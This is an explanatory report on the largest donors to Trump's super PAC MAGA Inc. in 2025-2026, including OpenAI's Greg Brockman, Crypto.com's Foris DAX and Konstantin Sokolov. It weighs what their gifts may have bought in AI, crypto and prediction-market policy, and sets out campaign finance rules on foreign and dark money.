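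The Brockmans' donation can't have caused Trump to adopt the view behind the December order, because he had already stated it in public. He revoked Joe Biden's main executive order on AI in January 2025, in his first week back in office. On 23 July, seven weeks before the gift, he launched his AI Action Plan and called for one federal standard in place of fifty state ones. Leading the Future's August programme matched a position that the White House already held.

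The donation could still have affected how far Trump went on pre-emption, or how quickly. After the Senate vote, the administration could have left pre-emption to Congress, but it chose to act by executive order. In May 2026 the White House came within a day of signing a 90-day review scheme, which shows that its policy was less settled than its speeches suggested. It was open to persuasion, so influence over it was valuable to an AI company. But Sacks, who already worked for Trump, reportedly changed the president's mind, and no account of that episode gives the Brockmans a role.

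Anthropic is a rough comparison. Sacks publicly accused it in 2025 of "fear-mongering" to win favourable regulation, months before it announced its $20 million for the other side. The administration seems to have judged AI companies by their views on regulation before it knew what most of them would give. That makes it less likely that OpenAI needed a donation to be on good terms with the White House, though it is weak evidence of what a donation might add.

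It is harder to judge whether the gift bought access. The Revolving Door Project calls Brockman a regular guest at White House events, and InternetUA reports that the couple attended a private October dinner at Mar-a-Lago with Trump and Google co-founder Sergey Brin. As president of OpenAI, Brockman would probably receive such invitations without giving anything. Showing that the money mattered would require comparing him with heads of similar companies who did not give, and there are too few of them for a fair test. Studies of donors in general are a better guide to what such gifts buy because they have larger samples.

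### OpenAI's staff and the second $25 million

The gift to Leading the Future caused more trouble inside OpenAI than the gift to Trump. At a meeting in May 2026, employees questioned Lehane about the company's relationship with the group. Some saw the donation as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block AI regulation, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that Stan summarises. Brockman said in an interview that month he did not agree with all the group's spending decisions.

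The Build American AI post about the Illinois bill, on 28 May, made the dispute public. Brockman replied the same day that the money for Leading the Future was his and his wife's, and had not come from OpenAI. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports, from internal Slack messages, that four days later Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, showed staff a preview of the company's statement distancing itself from outside political groups. About ten days after that, Brockman wrote to staff that he felt "terrible" about how much of a distraction the super PAC had become, and that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time". He made no public announcement, and the message became public only when The New York Times reported it on 30 September.

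Lovely's headline credits the employees with the reversal. The Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC, credits pressure from inside and outside the company. Brockman himself wrote that he regretted the effect on staff, which is good evidence that they influenced him. But Leading the Future had expected the second payment by the end of March, and it had not arrived when employees confronted Lehane in May. Brockman may already have had doubts by then, or the staff may have been complaining for longer than the published accounts show.

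In July, some employees also promised a combined total of just over $200,000 of their own money to the opposing Guardrails Alliance, according to Stan. That is less than one per cent of what the Brockmans gave Leading the Future. The staff's pressure on Brockman probably cost that group far more than their donations could, since it lost an expected $25 million.

None of this affected the money MAGA Inc. already had. Brockman's message to staff, as quoted, concerned only Leading the Future, and he has not said he regrets the gift to Trump's super PAC.

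### The boycott and the critics

A campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel ChatGPT over the MAGA Inc. donation. By mid-June 2026, the campaign said 700,000 people had pledged to do so, Everything-PR reported. That figure is the campaign's own count of pledges and doesn't show how many people cancelled, how many had been paying for the service, or how many came back.

A boycott of 700,000 people would be too small to show up in OpenAI's user numbers. In a July interview with Fortune, Brockman said ChatGPT had nearly a billion users. If every pledge had become a lost user, ChatGPT would have lost about 0.07% of its total. Losing 700,000 paying subscribers would have been noticeable, since they are a smaller group, but no one has published a count of cancellations.

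Other critics pointed to an apparent gap between Brockman's donations and his stated views. Shontell (2026) asked him in the same interview, *What it's like to be a founder of the most high-stakes startup*, about a proposal for an AI oversight body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. He called the idea "quite good" and said that uncertainty about the rules slowed everyone down. Later in 2026, he and five other technology executives signed an AI safety agreement with Trump that included independent audits. The Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網 reported in *OpenAI總裁捐2500萬美元挺反監管陣營 安全承諾遭質疑* that critics contrasted the agreement with his support for Leading the Future.

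Someone could consistently want a national body that the industry helps to run, accept audits under a voluntary agreement, and object to fifty states writing their own requirements. Build American AI's complaint about Illinois was that officials without enough expertise might run the audits badly or politically, and it said it favoured audits done well. The critics' strongest point is that each arrangement Brockman has backed would leave AI companies with more say over the rules than the state laws his money opposed would.

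### No sign of a second gift to MAGA Inc.

The couple decided to stop funding Leading the Future, and they also made no large gift to MAGA Inc. in the first two months of 2026. MAGA Inc.'s *FEC Form 3X* (2026) lists neither of them among the committee's January donors and shows that it took in only $1.5 million from all sources in February.

The Brockmans very probably gave to MAGA Inc. only once, though this is less certain for the later months. The committee raised about $160 million between January and mid-October 2026, and only $8.1 million of that had arrived by the end of February, so the remainder could easily include another eight-figure gift. But the committee reported monthly in 2026, and reporters were following the couple's giving closely, so a second donation would have been news. InternetUA's summary of the Vanity Fair profile, published on the day of the midterms, ranks the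 Brockmans among the country's 16 largest donors of the election cycle and lists only their 2025 gift to MAGA Inc.

### Other AI money in the fund

Others in the AI business had given to MAGA Inc. before the Brockmans. Its mid-year report lists gifts from Andreessen and from the chipmaker Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), whose processors run AI systems. The Independent also names as a donor Alexander Karp, the head of Palantir, which sells data-analysis and AI software to governments and companies.

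| Donor | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Greg and Anna Brockman | $25 million | September 2025 |
| Marc Andreessen | $3 million | February and March 2025 |
| AMD | $1 million | 14 January 2025 |
| Alexander Karp | $1 million | By the end of 2025 |

These gifts add up to $30 million, about a tenth of what MAGA Inc. raised between the 2024 election and the end of 2025. The total depends on who counts as an AI donor. Andreessen's firm also invests heavily in cryptocurrency, and AMD has business with Washington that has little to do with AI regulation, such as chip export licences. AMD gave six days before Trump's inauguration, when many large companies were trying to establish good relations with the new administration.

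Altman probably does not belong on the list. The Brennan Center names him among AI donors who gave "to the super PAC and the inauguration fund", which could be read to mean that he gave to both. His known gift to a Trump cause was $1 million for the inauguration, and the largest 2025 contributions Gizmodo found from him went to Virginia Democrats.

Without the Brockmans, the AI-linked gifts in the table total $5 million, the same amount that the nursing home operator Benjamin Landa gave.

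## Crypto.com's $20 million

Foris DAX, Inc. gave MAGA Inc. $20 million in the second half of 2025, the largest sum under any single name in the January filing. It is the American company behind Crypto.com, an exchange where customers trade cryptocurrencies and, in some places, contracts on the results of sports matches and other events. Foris DAX also gave before and after the period the filing covers, while the Brockmans seem to have given to MAGA Inc. only once. Foris DAX's known gifts total $35 million.

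### The company behind the name

Crypto.com is the name Foris DAX trades under in the United States, not a company it owns. When Foris DAX registered a political action committee with the FEC on 27 February 2026, the form listed the sponsor as "Foris Dax, Inc. d/b/a Crypto.com", where "d/b/a" means "doing business as". Writers have described the relationship differently. Singh called Foris DAX the operator of the exchange. The Brennan Center wrote in 2025 that it "does business as Crypto.com", but in 2026 called it the parent company, as did Bitcoin Magazine.

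Foris DAX, Inc. is the American arm of Crypto.com, a group headquartered in Singapore, so it is not Crypto.com's "parent." Sister companies such as Foris DAX Asia in Singapore and Foris DAX MT in Malta serve customers outside the United States.

The filing lists a company rather than its chief executive, Kris Marszalek, or another person because the money came from the company, and the committee has to report only a corporation's name. For some other businesses, the committee also names individuals. MAGA Inc.'s mid-year report, for example, attributes a $5 million gift from Extremity Care LLC to the firm's partners, one of whom, Scott Madden, has his own entry for $2.5 million. The Foris DAX entry has no such attribution.

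The PAC that the company registered in February 2026 is a separate channel, for limited donations from people such as its executives and shareholders.

### Gifts from February 2025 to January 2026

Foris DAX first gave $10 million on 14 February 2025. The $20 million in the January filing was two more gifts of $10 million each, according to Crypto News' *Crypto Exchanges Donate Over $21M to Pro-Trump Super PAC* (2026). Foris DAX gave another $5 million on 23 January 2026.

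NOTUS found that Crypto.com had not given to federal candidates or committees in earlier election cycles. The Brennan Center reports that the company had previously given $1 million to Trump's 2025 inaugural fund, which is not an election committee.

Foris DAX has given at least $35 million. That figure comes from a Bitcoin Magazine count made when MAGA Inc. had raised $342 million for the 2026 cycle, a total the committee passed before the end of June. The count made Foris DAX the largest corporate donor, with 29% of the $120.6 million that companies had given. MAGA Inc.'s February and July reports list no further gift from the company. PaidForPolitics still names Foris DAX first among the biggest donors in reports up to 14 October, but gives no amount. MAGA Inc. raised nearly $49 million between the start of August and that date, which could include another large gift from Foris DAX. Any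 gift between 15 October and 23 November could have been at most $9.9 million, the committee's total from all sources in that period.

### How the American arm of a foreign group may give

Whether the ban on foreign money stops Foris DAX from giving depends on the company's own legal status, where the money came from, and who decided to give it.

Federal law treats a company as foreign if it was set up under another country's laws or has its principal place of business abroad. A company formed under US state law and run from within the US is domestic, even if foreigners own every share. Foris DAX reports an office in Tyler, Texas, which is consistent with domestic status, though an address alone doesn't prove where the company is run.

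A domestic subsidiary must then give from money it earned in the United States. Its parent may not supply the money, lend it or pay it back later. The FEC spelled this out in a 2006 advisory opinion for TransCanada, a Canadian pipeline company whose American subsidiaries wanted to give in state and local elections. A subsidiary had to be able to show, by a reasonable accounting method, that it had enough money of its own after leaving out anything the parent had given or lent it. (The question did not arise for super PACs in 2006, because there weren't any.)

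The law also allows only US citizens and permanent residents to direct the decision or take part in it, even indirectly. A company with foreign directors can meet this condition by leaving decisions about political gifts to a committee of citizens and permanent residents. If an executive at the foreign parent helps choose the recipient, the gift is illegal even if every dollar came from American customers.

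The FEC has enforced this rule against a company and a super PAC. American Pacific International Capital, a California company with Chinese owners, gave $1.3 million to Right to Rise USA, the super PAC behind Jeb Bush's 2016 presidential campaign. Foreign nationals on the company's board had helped decide to make the contribution. In 2019 the FEC announced penalties of $550,000 for the company and $390,000 for the super PAC, which had solicited the money.

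MAGA Inc.'s reports could not have exposed a breach of that kind. The entry for the January 2026 gift lists the donor's name and Texas address, the date and the amount. The form has no field for who owns a corporate donor, which earnings paid for the gift or who approved it. Foris DAX is privately held, so outsiders can't look up whether its American business earned $35 million. The PAC's registration lists Danny Baci as treasurer and Erin Lama as assistant treasurer, but they may have had no part in the company's gifts to MAGA Inc.

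None of this is evidence that Foris DAX broke the rule. Large foreign groups with American subsidiaries know about the rule, and a company giving eight-figure sums can afford lawyers to help it comply. But the public has to take that compliance on trust, and since April 2025 the FEC has had too few members to open an investigation.

### The SEC inquiry

Crypto.com's most serious problem in Washington before Trump took office was with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares and other investments. The SEC was investigating the company over alleged trading in unregistered securities, according to Public Citizen. If a cryptocurrency token counts as a security, the businesses that issue or trade it have to register with the SEC and follow its rules. Crypto.com sued to stop the SEC in October 2024, arguing that the agency had no such authority over the tokens on the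 company's exchange. It dropped the suit that December, after Trump won the election.

Foris DAX gave its first $10 million two months later. On 27 March 2025, six weeks after the gift, Crypto.com announced that the SEC had closed the investigation without taking action.

Crypto.com would very likely have got the same decision from the SEC without giving MAGA Inc. anything. The decision was about one company and its timing looks bad, but the SEC was closing crypto cases across the industry that spring. It dropped its lawsuit against Coinbase, the largest American exchange, in late February, and ended inquiries into several other firms around the same time. Coinbase had put most of its political money into Fairshake, the industry's own super PAC, rather than MAGA Inc. Trump had also promised crypto supporters in July 2024 that he would replace the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, whom the industry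 blamed for the cases.

It's harder to say whether political money mattered to the wider retreat. Coinbase and other companies that benefited had given to Trump's inauguration, so there is no clean group of non-donors to compare them with.

### Business with Trump's own company

Crypto.com also became a business partner of Trump Media & Technology Group, which runs the social network Truth Social. Trump is its largest shareholder, through a trust that his son Donald Trump Jr. controls. The agreements overlap with the gifts:

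| Date | Gift to MAGA Inc. | Other dealings |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2025 | $10 million | |
| 24 March 2025 | | Preliminary agreement with Trump Media on investment funds |
| 27 March 2025 | | Crypto.com announces the end of the SEC inquiry |
| 26 August 2025 | | Agreement with Trump Media on Crypto.com's token |
| 28 October 2025 | | Agreement to offer prediction markets on Truth Social |
| July to December 2025 | $20 million | |
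| 23 January 2026 | $5 million | |
| 17 February 2026 | | Federal regulator backs Crypto.com's position on prediction markets |

Under the March agreement, Crypto.com was to provide the technology for exchange-traded funds (funds that investors buy and sell like shares) under a Trump Media brand. In the August agreement, Trump Media said it would buy $105 million of Cronos, the token linked to Crypto.com, and Crypto.com said it would buy $50 million of Trump Media's shares. The two also planned a new company whose main business would be holding Cronos. In October they announced Truth Predict, a service that would let Truth Social users trade event contracts through Crypto.com's American derivatives exchange.

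The $50 million share purchase was larger than all of Foris DAX's known gifts to MAGA Inc. combined. Crypto.com received shares for its investment and also gained a large buyer for its token. A gift to a super PAC gives a company no asset to record on its balance sheet, and the super PAC has to spend the money on politics.

The partnership makes it much harder to work out what the gifts achieved. Trump's company, in which he had a stake, stood to earn money from prediction markets, so he would have had a financial reason to favour Crypto.com's side on the issue even if Foris DAX had given MAGA Inc. nothing.

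### Who regulates prediction markets

A prediction market sells contracts that pay a fixed amount, often $1, if a stated event happens. If a contract on a team winning costs 60 cents, traders collectively put the team's chances at roughly 60%. Exchanges such as Crypto.com's say these contracts are derivatives, financial products whose value depends on something else. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates derivatives nationally. Many states say that a contract on a football match is a bet, which would let them require a gambling licence, tax it or ban it.

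Crypto.com had a direct interest in whether states could regulate its sports contracts. Nevada's gambling regulator ordered it to stop offering them there in 2025. The company sued, arguing that its federal licence overrode state gambling law. In October a federal judge refused to block the state from enforcing its law while the case continued, and Crypto.com appealed. On 17 February 2026 the CFTC filed a brief in that appeal claiming sole authority over these markets. Its chairman, Michael Selig, announced the same week that the federal government intended to regulate them and exclude the states, which NOTUS described as a massive win for Crypto.com.

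The brief came 25 days after the $5 million gift. Crypto.com also spent nearly $2 million in 2025 lobbying federal policymakers, including the CFTC, according to NOTUS. Its gifts that year were about 15 times larger. The lobbying records are better evidence of what the company wanted than the gifts, because they show which agency it was trying to persuade.

The CFTC filed its brief in Crypto.com's case, but the claim covers every exchange of this kind. Kalshi and Polymarket, which NOTUS calls prediction market giants, stood to gain at least as much, and both had taken on Donald Trump Jr. as an adviser. The CFTC had already moved in this direction in May 2025, when it dropped its appeal in a case Kalshi had won over election contracts. The February decision therefore looks much more like help for an industry than a favour to one donor, and judges could reject the brief's argument.

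Online betting companies are on the other side, because they lose customers if prediction markets can offer sports contracts without state licences. Two of the largest, FanDuel and DraftKings, each gave $19.5 million to a super PAC called Win for America, according to Bitcoin Magazine.

Crypto.com's arguments against the SEC and Nevada show what it wanted from the government, but not why it gave $35 million to Trump's super PAC. NOTUS asked the company about its donations and got no reply.

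### Other crypto donors

Crypto.com was the largest of many crypto donors. When Foris DAX had given only its first $10 million, Public Citizen had already counted $41.7 million from crypto companies, executives and investors. Several of the other companies gave in the weeks around Trump's inauguration:

| Donor | Business | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockchain.com | Exchange and digital wallets | $5 million | 28 February 2025 |
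| BitGo | Storage of crypto for institutions | $1 million | 9 January 2025 |
| Exodus Movement | Digital wallets | $1 million | 13 January 2025 |
| Input Output Global | Developer of the Cardano network | $1 million | 31 January 2025 |
| Ava Labs | Developer of the Avalanche network | $1 million | 2 April 2025 |

Crypto News named a second exchange, Gemini, as a donor of 1.5 million USDC, a token designed to stay worth one dollar. That is probably a misreading. MAGA Inc.'s mid-year report lists the same amount on 25 April 2025, with a note that the coins were "liquidated via Gemini Trust" and that the purchaser was unknown. The entry mentions Gemini because the committee used it to convert donated coins into dollars, so it doesn't show who donated them.

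Two smaller Gemini entries in that report probably reflect a donation from Blockchain Game Partners, the company behind the GALA token, rather than gifts from Gemini. They record the committee's sales of some GALA coins for $401,343.06 and 100 USDC for $97. Four weeks later, the company gave $598,559.94. The three amounts add up to exactly $1 million, so the company seems to have given most of its donation in dollars and the rest in coins, after a small test payment.

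Gemini's founders, the twins Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss, personally gave MAGA Inc. $10 million in June 2026. By then, the Trump administration had moved to vacate an enforcement action against their exchange, according to Brewster (2026) in *Crypto Investor Twins Gave MAGA Inc. PAC $10 Million After Regulatory Win*. Crypto.com made its first gift before the SEC's decision in its case, whereas the twins gave after the administration had acted. Their donation could have been a reward or a bid for future goodwill, but it could have influenced the administration's earlier decision only if officials had expected it.

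## Konstantin Sokolov and the other large donors

Konstantin Sokolov, a private equity investor from Chicago, gave MAGA Inc. $11 million, the third-largest sum in the January filing after those from the Brockmans and Foris DAX. He was probably known to few readers of that news, unlike OpenAI and Crypto.com. He did not reply when NOTUS asked about his donations.

### Who Sokolov is

Sokolov was born in Russia and studied mathematics and computer science at St Petersburg State University. He later took an executive MBA at the University of Chicago. *Konstantin Sokolov, MBA ’05*, from the university's Polsky Center, outlines his career. He began at Qwest, an American telephone company, where he led work to modernise the US government's telecommunications systems. He then ran strategy and acquisitions at the energy company Centrica.

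He now chairs IJS Investments, the private equity firm he founded, which invests in infrastructure, technology and financial services. He is a major shareholder in Viva, Armenia's largest telecoms provider, and chairs a consortium that plans to link Europe and Africa with clean energy and data connections. *Inside Trump Donor Konstantin Sokolov's Business Ties to Russia* (Lautman and Luchkov, 2026), a critical investigation published on Substack, describes him as an American businessman and also lists mining and data centres among his interests, with projects in Europe, Armenia and Central Asia. His birthplace doesn't affect his right to give, because the ban on foreign money does not cover US citizens.

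Before 2025, Sokolov had made only a few political contributions, each of four figures, though he was already giving much more to other causes. In 2025 he also gave the University of Chicago $100 million for its executive MBA programme, nine times what he gave MAGA Inc.

### When the $11 million arrived

MAGA Inc. received Sokolov's $11 million in November 2025, according to the Brennan Center. The committee's reports are consistent with that date. Its mid-year report does not list Sokolov, so he gave nothing before July. NOTUS, using full-year figures, reports the same $11 million total as the January filing, so he also gave nothing in the last nine days of December.

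NOTUS reported "checks worth a combined $11 million", so Sokolov made more than one payment. One listing of his donations shows a single contribution of $10 million. That could be the largest payment, with another $1 million sent separately, but neither NOTUS nor the Brennan Center says how the total was divided. In October 2026, Lautman and Luchkov still put his giving to MAGA Inc. at $11 million, with hundreds of thousands of dollars more for other Republican committees.

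Sokolov's gift to the White House ballroom became public before his $11 million donation. Audacy's *White House donor list for Trump's ballroom includes Chicago entrepreneur* reported in October 2025 that he was one of 37 donors the White House had named. The list did not include the amount he gave.

Nobody outside Sokolov's circle knows why he gave to either. Crypto.com had an open SEC inquiry and a lawsuit over prediction markets, so outsiders could see what it needed from the government. No need that specific is apparent from the businesses listed in Sokolov's university profile. Cross-border telecom and energy projects depend on governments, so an investor in them has a general reason to want friends in Washington. But Sokolov could give $100 million to his old university, so he could also afford an eight-figure political gift without expecting anything back.

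Journalists scrutinized Sokolov much more closely in 2026, after the State Department chose him to chair a $201 million investment fund and the administration allowed a firm with ties to him to deal with a sanctioned Russian bank. The headlines of Kenner's *Trump administration gave firm with ties to ballroom donor the green light* (2026) and Talking Points Memo's *A Ballroom Donor, a Sanctions Waiver, $201 Million in Public Money* (2026) both identify him by the ballroom gift, not the super PAC gift. Anyone who thinks his money helped him would have to determine which of the two gifts did.

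### The other donors in the January filing

Stephen Schwarzman, the head of Blackstone, gave $5 million in December 2025. Schouten calls him a Republican mega-donor, so a gift that large was normal for him. Her report includes no explanation from him for the donation.

Benjamin Landa gave $5 million in August. He built one of New York's largest nursing home businesses, and in January 2026 Trump nominated him as ambassador to Hungary. He did not answer NOTUS's questions either.

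Asha Jadeja, a venture capitalist, gave $5 million in the autumn. MAGA Inc.'s mid-year report shows an earlier $100,000 from her on 15 January 2025, five days before the inauguration. The report lists her occupation as retired. Samaja (2026), an Indian newspaper, put her total at just over $5.1 million. The largest of her earlier gifts that NOTUS mentions was $33,400 to a fundraising committee for Hillary Clinton in 2016.

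Jadeja is the only one of these donors who explained her reasons at any length. Besides criticizing the Biden administration, she told NOTUS that Democrats' opposition to voter ID had alarmed her after 30 years in the party. She credited Trump with mostly closing the border and attracting foreign investment, and said she liked MAGA Inc.'s polling data. On social media, she campaigns against a proposed wealth tax in California and promotes ties between the US and India.

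She said that giving brought no special privileges. She has posted photographs of herself with Vice President JD Vance, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and House Speaker Mike Johnson. The one with Johnson dates from August, before her $5 million gift, which offers her claim some support because the meeting can't have been a reward for that gift. But her $100,000 gift came earlier, and politicians may also be friendly to someone they hope will give.

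Jared Isaacman, a technology billionaire, gave $1 million on 30 June, the last day covered by the mid-year report, and another $1 million in September. The January filing therefore includes only half of his $2 million. The Senate confirmed him as head of NASA in December.

Juul Labs, which makes e-cigarettes, gave $1 million in the second half of the year. RAI Services, part of the cigarette maker Reynolds American, had given $1 million in February and another $1 million in June, and Altria had given $1 million in May. Together the three companies gave $4 million, nearly as much as Schwarzman. The Food and Drug Administration decides which nicotine products all three may sell.

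### The largest sources over the whole year

Foris DAX, the Brockmans and Sokolov gave $66 million between them in 2025. If MAGA Inc. had spent none of that money, it would have made up only 22% of the $304.4 million in the bank at the end of the year. The ranking looks quite different once it includes the gifts from before July:

| Source | January to June | July to December | 2025 total |
|---|---|---|---|
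| Foris DAX (Crypto.com) | $10 million | $20 million | $30 million |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | None | $25 million | $25 million |
| Energy Transfer and Kelcy Warren | $25 million | None | $25 million |
| Securing American Greatness | $13.75 million | Over $7 million | Over $21 million |
| Jeffrey Yass | $16 million | None | $16 million |
| Konstantin Sokolov | None | $11 million | $11 million |

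Energy Transfer, Warren, Yass and Securing American Greatness gave $54.75 million before July, almost as much as the $56 million from the three donors named in the January headlines. The earlier gifts had been public since the end of July.

Warren gave $12.5 million on 20 February 2025, and Energy Transfer gave the same amount a day later. The matching sums suggest that the two gifts were planned together, although Warren gave his own money and the company gave money that belonged to its shareholders. In its filing, MAGA Inc. listed the company as trading on the New York Stock Exchange and named no individual behind the gift.

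Yass, a co-founder of the trading firm Susquehanna, gave $1 million on 17 January and $15 million on 6 March. His firm holds a large stake in TikTok's Chinese parent company, and Congress had voted to ban the video app unless it changed owners.

Below these six came seven sources that each gave $5 million in the first half of the year:

| Source | Date |
|---|---|
| United Healthcare Services, a health insurer | 14 January |
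| Tools for Humanity, an identity and crypto company | 14 January |
| Extremity Care, a wound-care company | 24 February |
| Blockchain.com, a crypto exchange | 28 February |
| Ronald Lauder, an heir to the Estée Lauder cosmetics fortune | 24 March |
| Jeffrey Sprecher, head of the company that owns the New York Stock Exchange, and his wife Kelly Loeffler | 25 June |
| Elon Musk | 27 June |

Schwarzman, Landa and Jadeja bring the total to 16 sources, counting each couple as one and Warren and his company as one. They gave about $178 million, or 62% of what MAGA Inc. took in during 2025. The Brennan Center found that donors of $5 million or more gave the same share over a slightly longer period.

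The Brennan Center seemed to count Sam Altman among the super PAC's donors, perhaps because of the gift from Tools for Humanity, which he co-founded. The money came from the company, and MAGA Inc.'s mid-year report has no entry for Altman himself. Still, a company closely linked to OpenAI's chief executive gave to the super PAC eight months before the Brockmans did.

Sprecher gave $5 million, and the committee reassigned half of it to his wife, Loeffler, who runs the Small Business Administration, so the filing names both as donors. In August 2025, NOTUS reported that she was the only cabinet official to have given that year.

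A donor may not stay on good terms with the president. Musk gave his $5 million shortly after expressing regret for a public quarrel with Trump, the Brennan Center reported in 2025. Within days he was attacking Trump's main budget bill again and promising to support a Republican congressman who had opposed it.

### Securing American Greatness

Securing American Greatness, MAGA Inc.'s fourth-largest source of money in 2025, is a dark money nonprofit that supported Trump's 2024 campaign. It gave MAGA Inc. $13.75 million on 30 June and more than $7 million later in the year. If the later money arrived after 22 December, it would account for most of the roughly $10 million that MAGA Inc. received in the last nine days of the year.

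A donor can stay unnamed because the law treats each transfer separately. Suppose someone gives $5 million to a nonprofit of this kind. The nonprofit must file a tax return, but the public version omits its donors' names. When the nonprofit later gives money to a super PAC, the super PAC must report the nonprofit as the donor. Both organisations have then met their reporting duties without publicly naming the person who gave the $5 million. MAGA Inc.'s entry for the June gift lists Securing American Greatness as the donor, with an address in West Palm Beach, Florida.

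The law limits this arrangement in two ways. A nonprofit whose main purpose is to influence federal elections has to register as a political committee and name its donors. A donor also may not give a nonprofit money with instructions to pass it on to the super PAC, because the law forbids giving in another person's name. But such instructions would be private, so outsiders could not tell an illegal pass-through from a legal gift unless someone leaked the details or an investigator obtained them.

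Nothing published shows that Securing American Greatness broke these rules. It had plenty of money from before 2025, and it spends on other things, including more than $4 million on a proposed ballot measure in Utah to repeal the state's law against gerrymandering (drawing electoral districts to favour one party).

Securing American Greatness may have supplied more of MAGA Inc.'s money than the $21 million it gave directly. On 30 April 2025 MAGA Inc. also received $10.56 million from its predecessor, Make America Great Again Inc., which had got most of its late-2024 money from Securing American Greatness. The older committee held only $6.9 million on 25 November 2024, so it must have received at least $3.7 million more before the transfer, perhaps from late gifts or refunds on unused advertising. Its account mixed money from different sources, so the transferred dollars can't be traced to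 particular donors. If the whole transfer came from Securing American Greatness, money from unnamed donors would make up about 11% of MAGA Inc.'s 2025 receipts, rather than 7%.

### How many of the donors were new to large political giving

NOTUS described the people behind MAGA Inc.'s growth as a new generation of megadonors with little or no history of federal giving. Lubin, in *Trump’s biggest donors in 2025 were AI CEOs, a TikTok board member*, likewise reported that many of the wealthy donors had never given to the super PAC before. The description fits some of the largest names well and others not at all:

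| Donor | To MAGA Inc. in 2025 | Earlier federal giving |
|---|---|---|
| Foris DAX | $30 million | None in previous election cycles |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | $25 million | $2,700 was Greg's largest gift |
| Konstantin Sokolov | $11 million | A few four-figure gifts |
| Asha Jadeja | $5.1 million | $33,400 in 2016 |
| Jeffrey Yass | $16 million | Over $50 million to one super PAC |
| Stephen Schwarzman | $5 million | An established Republican mega-donor |

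The first four gave $61 million of the $102 million in the January filing, or 60%, and $71 million over the full year, about a quarter of the total. The phrase "new generation" therefore fits the second half of 2025 much better than the first, when Yass and other experienced donors gave heavily.

A quarter is probably too low an estimate of the new money. Some of the companies that gave $1 million or $5 million around the inauguration may have been just as new to this kind of giving, and NOTUS doesn't give a history for Landa. The unnamed people behind Securing American Greatness could be newcomers or veterans. Any claim that a donor is new is also a little uncertain, because federal records would not show past gifts to dark money groups.

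Yass is a more experienced donor than Sokolov, and his record shows which policies and candidates he supports, whoever is president. Sludge's *TikTok Billionaire Donates Millions to Trump as He Repeatedly Delays Ban* (2025) reported that Yass had given more than $50 million over the years to the super PAC of the Club for Growth, which backs candidates who favour low taxes and small government. In 2025 he gave nearly $54.5 million to federal candidates and committees, 29% of it to MAGA Inc. More than nine-tenths of Sokolov's known political money went to MAGA Inc., so his record shows mainly that he gave to a sitting president's super PAC.

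One would expect that pattern from someone buying goodwill, but new donors can have other reasons. Jadeja says she changed her mind, and many voters without business in Washington share her complaints about the Democrats. Fundraisers may also have approached people for the first time.

Several of the Republican Party's biggest donors, including Sheldon Adelson, Bernie Marcus and David Koch, have died, and Robert Mercer has almost stopped giving. NOTUS concluded that newer donors had more than made up for the loss, but the party can't count on all of them to keep giving. Jadeja, the only one of the new individual donors to respond to NOTUS, said she would probably give "a little bit" in future, and to general funds instead of particular candidates.

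## Whether donors received favourable decisions

Newspapers and advocacy groups have found many government decisions that helped Trump's large donors, including donors to MAGA Inc., but they haven't compared these donors with similar people who gave nothing. Academic studies have made that kind of comparison, mostly for much smaller gifts, and their results are mixed.

### Four surveys of donors and benefits

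The largest survey is the New York Times article *Hundreds of Big Post-Election Donors Have Benefited From Trump’s Return to Office* (Yourish, Vogel and Smart, 2025). The Times used FEC filings to list everyone who had given at least $250,000 to Trump's second inauguration or to MAGA Inc. after the 2024 election. It then used interviews and documents to add donors to causes that don't have to name their supporters, such as the White House ballroom. The 346 donors on the list had given more than half a billion dollars in total. At least 197 of them (57%) had benefited from actions or statements by Trump or his administration, or belonged to an industry that had. The MAGA Inc. data stopped at 30 June 2025, so the survey missed the gifts in the January filing. The Times has no party affiliation, though its editorial board endorsed Trump's opponent in 2024.

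The Brennan Center, which wants stricter limits on political money, looked mainly at MAGA Inc. in its February 2026 analysis and set no rule for which donors to discuss. It described how the largest donors' industries stood to gain from Trump's policies, then named six donors of $1 million or more who benefited more personally. Four got government posts, and Trump pardoned a close relative of each of the other two.

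Popular Information, a left-leaning newsletter, identified donors who were seeking favourable treatment or had recently received it. Crosby and Sims (2026), in *How MAGA Inc. raised so much money*, described at least seven such cases and called them a pattern, but conceded that correlation is not causation.

On the same day, 29 September 2026, Center for American Progress Action's *How President Trump and His Administration Are Benefiting MAGA Inc. Super PAC* (2026) argued that the committee's donors were receiving contracts, pardons and favourable regulatory actions while costs rose for American families. It appeared five weeks before the midterms. The group describes itself as nonpartisan. *Center for American Progress (CAP)*, a profile on InfluenceWatch, a site run by a conservative research group, calls the group's sister organisation, the Center for American Progress, a left-of-center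 think tank.

| Survey | Donors | What counted as a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Yourish and colleagues | 346 who gave $250,000 or more to Trump's causes | Pardons, posts, contracts, access, dropped cases, and policies that helped the donor's industry |
| Brennan Center | MAGA Inc.'s largest donors, plus some who gave $1 million or more | Posts, pardons, and policies that helped the donor's industry |
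| Crosby and Sims | MAGA Inc. donors with business before the government | Loans, rule changes, support in court, and a lack of enforcement |
| Center for American Progress Action | MAGA Inc. donors | Contracts, pardons and regulatory actions |

The publishers' politics probably influenced which cases they chose more than how they reported the facts, because anyone can check the gifts against FEC records. How each publisher defined a benefit makes a bigger difference than its politics. The Financial Times' *How dozens of Trump's donors have benefited from his second term* counted at least 30 donors who had benefited from White House moves and had together given more than $116 million. The New York Times count is over six times higher, partly because a company could qualify when its whole industry gained.

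### The Walczak and Herrera pardons

Paul Walczak pleaded guilty to employment tax crimes. A judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $4.4 million in restitution. His mother, Elizabeth Fago, a former health care entrepreneur, gave MAGA Inc. $1 million and attended a donor dinner with Trump. Trump pardoned Walczak on 23 April 2025, less than three weeks after the dinner and before Walczak had reported to prison. The pardon also spared him the restitution, which was more than four times his mother's gift.

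Walczak's pardon application mentioned his mother's political donations, according to the Brennan Center. That is unusually direct evidence that the family thought her giving would help. It doesn't show that Trump granted the pardon for that reason, or that anyone asked for the $1 million in return. The application may also have been referring to donations made before the $1 million, since Fago had supported Republicans before.

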